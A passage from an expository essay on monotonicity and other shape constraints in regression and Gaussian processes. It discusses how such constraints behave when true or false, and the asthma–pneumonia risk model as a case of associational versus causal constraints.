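If the constraint is true, more data bring the estimate closer to the truth. Bachoc and colleagues proved that GP predictions converge to the true values with or without the constraint. Yagi and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of their own constrained estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of observations and d the number of inputs. Reducing this error tenfold therefore takes about 18 times as many observations with one input, and about 180 times as many with five. A true constraint can help when data are scarce. In a simulation with four inputs and 100 observations, the constraints reduced the typical error across the input range from 0.48 to 0.32.

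If the constraint is false, the estimate converges to the permitted function closest to the truth. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen, 2013) studies least-squares fits that can never decrease. When the true values rise steadily, the mean squared error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of observations. When they fall throughout, the closest permitted fit is a flat line at their average, and the estimate approaches it faster, at a rate of about (log n)/n. If the true values fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, the fit would settle at 0.5 everywhere. *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression* (2013) similarly shows that a convex fit to a concave function approaches a straight line.

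A fit can therefore stabilize sooner under a false constraint than under a true one, so stable predictions are not evidence that the constraint is right. Narrow credible intervals are not evidence of this either. *Posterior Convergence of Gaussian and General Stochastic Process Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2018) shows that when the model excludes the true function, the posterior can concentrate around the closest functions the model allows. This is harmless in the paper's example, where a smooth model misses only isolated jumps. With a seriously wrong constraint, the intervals could become very narrow around the wrong curve.

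Two papers prove that constrained Gaussian processes (GPs) concentrate around the true function, but only when that function is compatible with the constraint. In *Gaussian Process Regression and Classification under Mathematical Constraints with Learning Guarantees*, Liu (2019) assumes that the true function satisfies a soft constraint roughly as well as the zero function does. In *Posterior contraction rates for constrained deep Gaussian processes*, Bachoc and Lagnoux (2021) study GPs applied one after another and assume that each stage of the true function stays within the imposed limits.

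Even a true constraint can produce misleading credible intervals. In *Mass-shifting phenomenon of truncated multivariate normal priors*, Zhou, Ray and colleagues (2020) fitted an increasing function that was almost flat in one region, using 100 observations and 50 of Maatouk and Bay's basis functions. The 95% intervals missed the function over a substantial part of the range.

The truncation causes this. Neighbouring slopes in a GP are strongly correlated. If one slope is zero, its neighbour is equally likely to be positive or negative, so truncation discards half of these cases. If the slope is 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the neighbour is positive 98% of the time, so truncation discards only 2%. Truncation therefore favours steep curves over flat ones, and the effect grows with the number of slopes. With 500 observations, 250 basis functions gave a larger error than 50. Zhou and colleagues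 reduced the problem by giving each coefficient an extra scale factor that can shrink it towards zero.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a case where the data appeared to contradict medical knowledge. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

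Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have put them in danger. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way to know what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

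Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model, made up of curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs, to data on 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, possibly for the same reason. Experts can correct such a model by removing the asthma term or changing it to raise the predicted risk.

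Whether "asthma never lowers risk" is the right constraint depends on what the model should predict. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, and for that purpose the constraint is false. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues state that asthma patients' risk is much higher if they are not hospitalized, so for this purpose the constraint is right. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for actuarial use but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

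But a true constraint does not turn the data into evidence about untreated patients. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma, and that 5% of them die when treated in intensive care but 20% would die if sent home. Of the other patients, 10% die. If asthma is the model's only input, the best fit that obeys the constraint gives both groups the average risk, 9.5%. The model no longer predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, but 9.5% is less than half their risk at home. A hospital that admitted only patients with a predicted risk above 15% would still send the patients with asthma home.

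The constraint could also fail because it guarantees only that asthma does not lower the predicted risk when every other input stays the same. Wheezing is another input, so a black box could learn that wheezing is protective and still lower the predicted risk for many asthma patients.

Adding the treatment as an input may not solve the problem. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) discusses the same case and warns that including such variables may not be enough, because some lie between the cause and the outcome. Also, if nearly all asthma patients went to intensive care, the data would contain hardly any who were treated at home.

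"Asthma never lowers risk" can be a causal constraint or an associational one. The causal constraint is that the same patient, under the same care, would never have a lower risk with asthma than without it. The associational constraint is that patients with asthma do not have a lower average risk than patients without it, under whatever care each group received. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) notes that data cannot directly confirm a causal monotonicity assumption, although it sometimes has testable consequences. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) treats monotonicity and the absence of confounding (distortion of the comparison by other factors) as separate assumptions. A causal rule carries over to observed averages only if confounding does not reverse the pattern.

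The formal tests of monotonicity examine the observed association. On the pneumonia data, they could correctly reject "patients with asthma die more often", but that would not show that asthma is harmless. Agrell's argument has the same gap, because when a model breaks, the observations and the constraint may both be correct but describe different quantities.

Burst tests largely avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the depth of the defect, but records from working pipelines may still have it. If operators clamp steel sleeves around the deepest defects, those pipes may burst less often than pipes with shallower defects. A deeper defect would still weaken the pipe itself, but a model trained on the records would learn the opposite unless its inputs also showed which pipes had sleeves.
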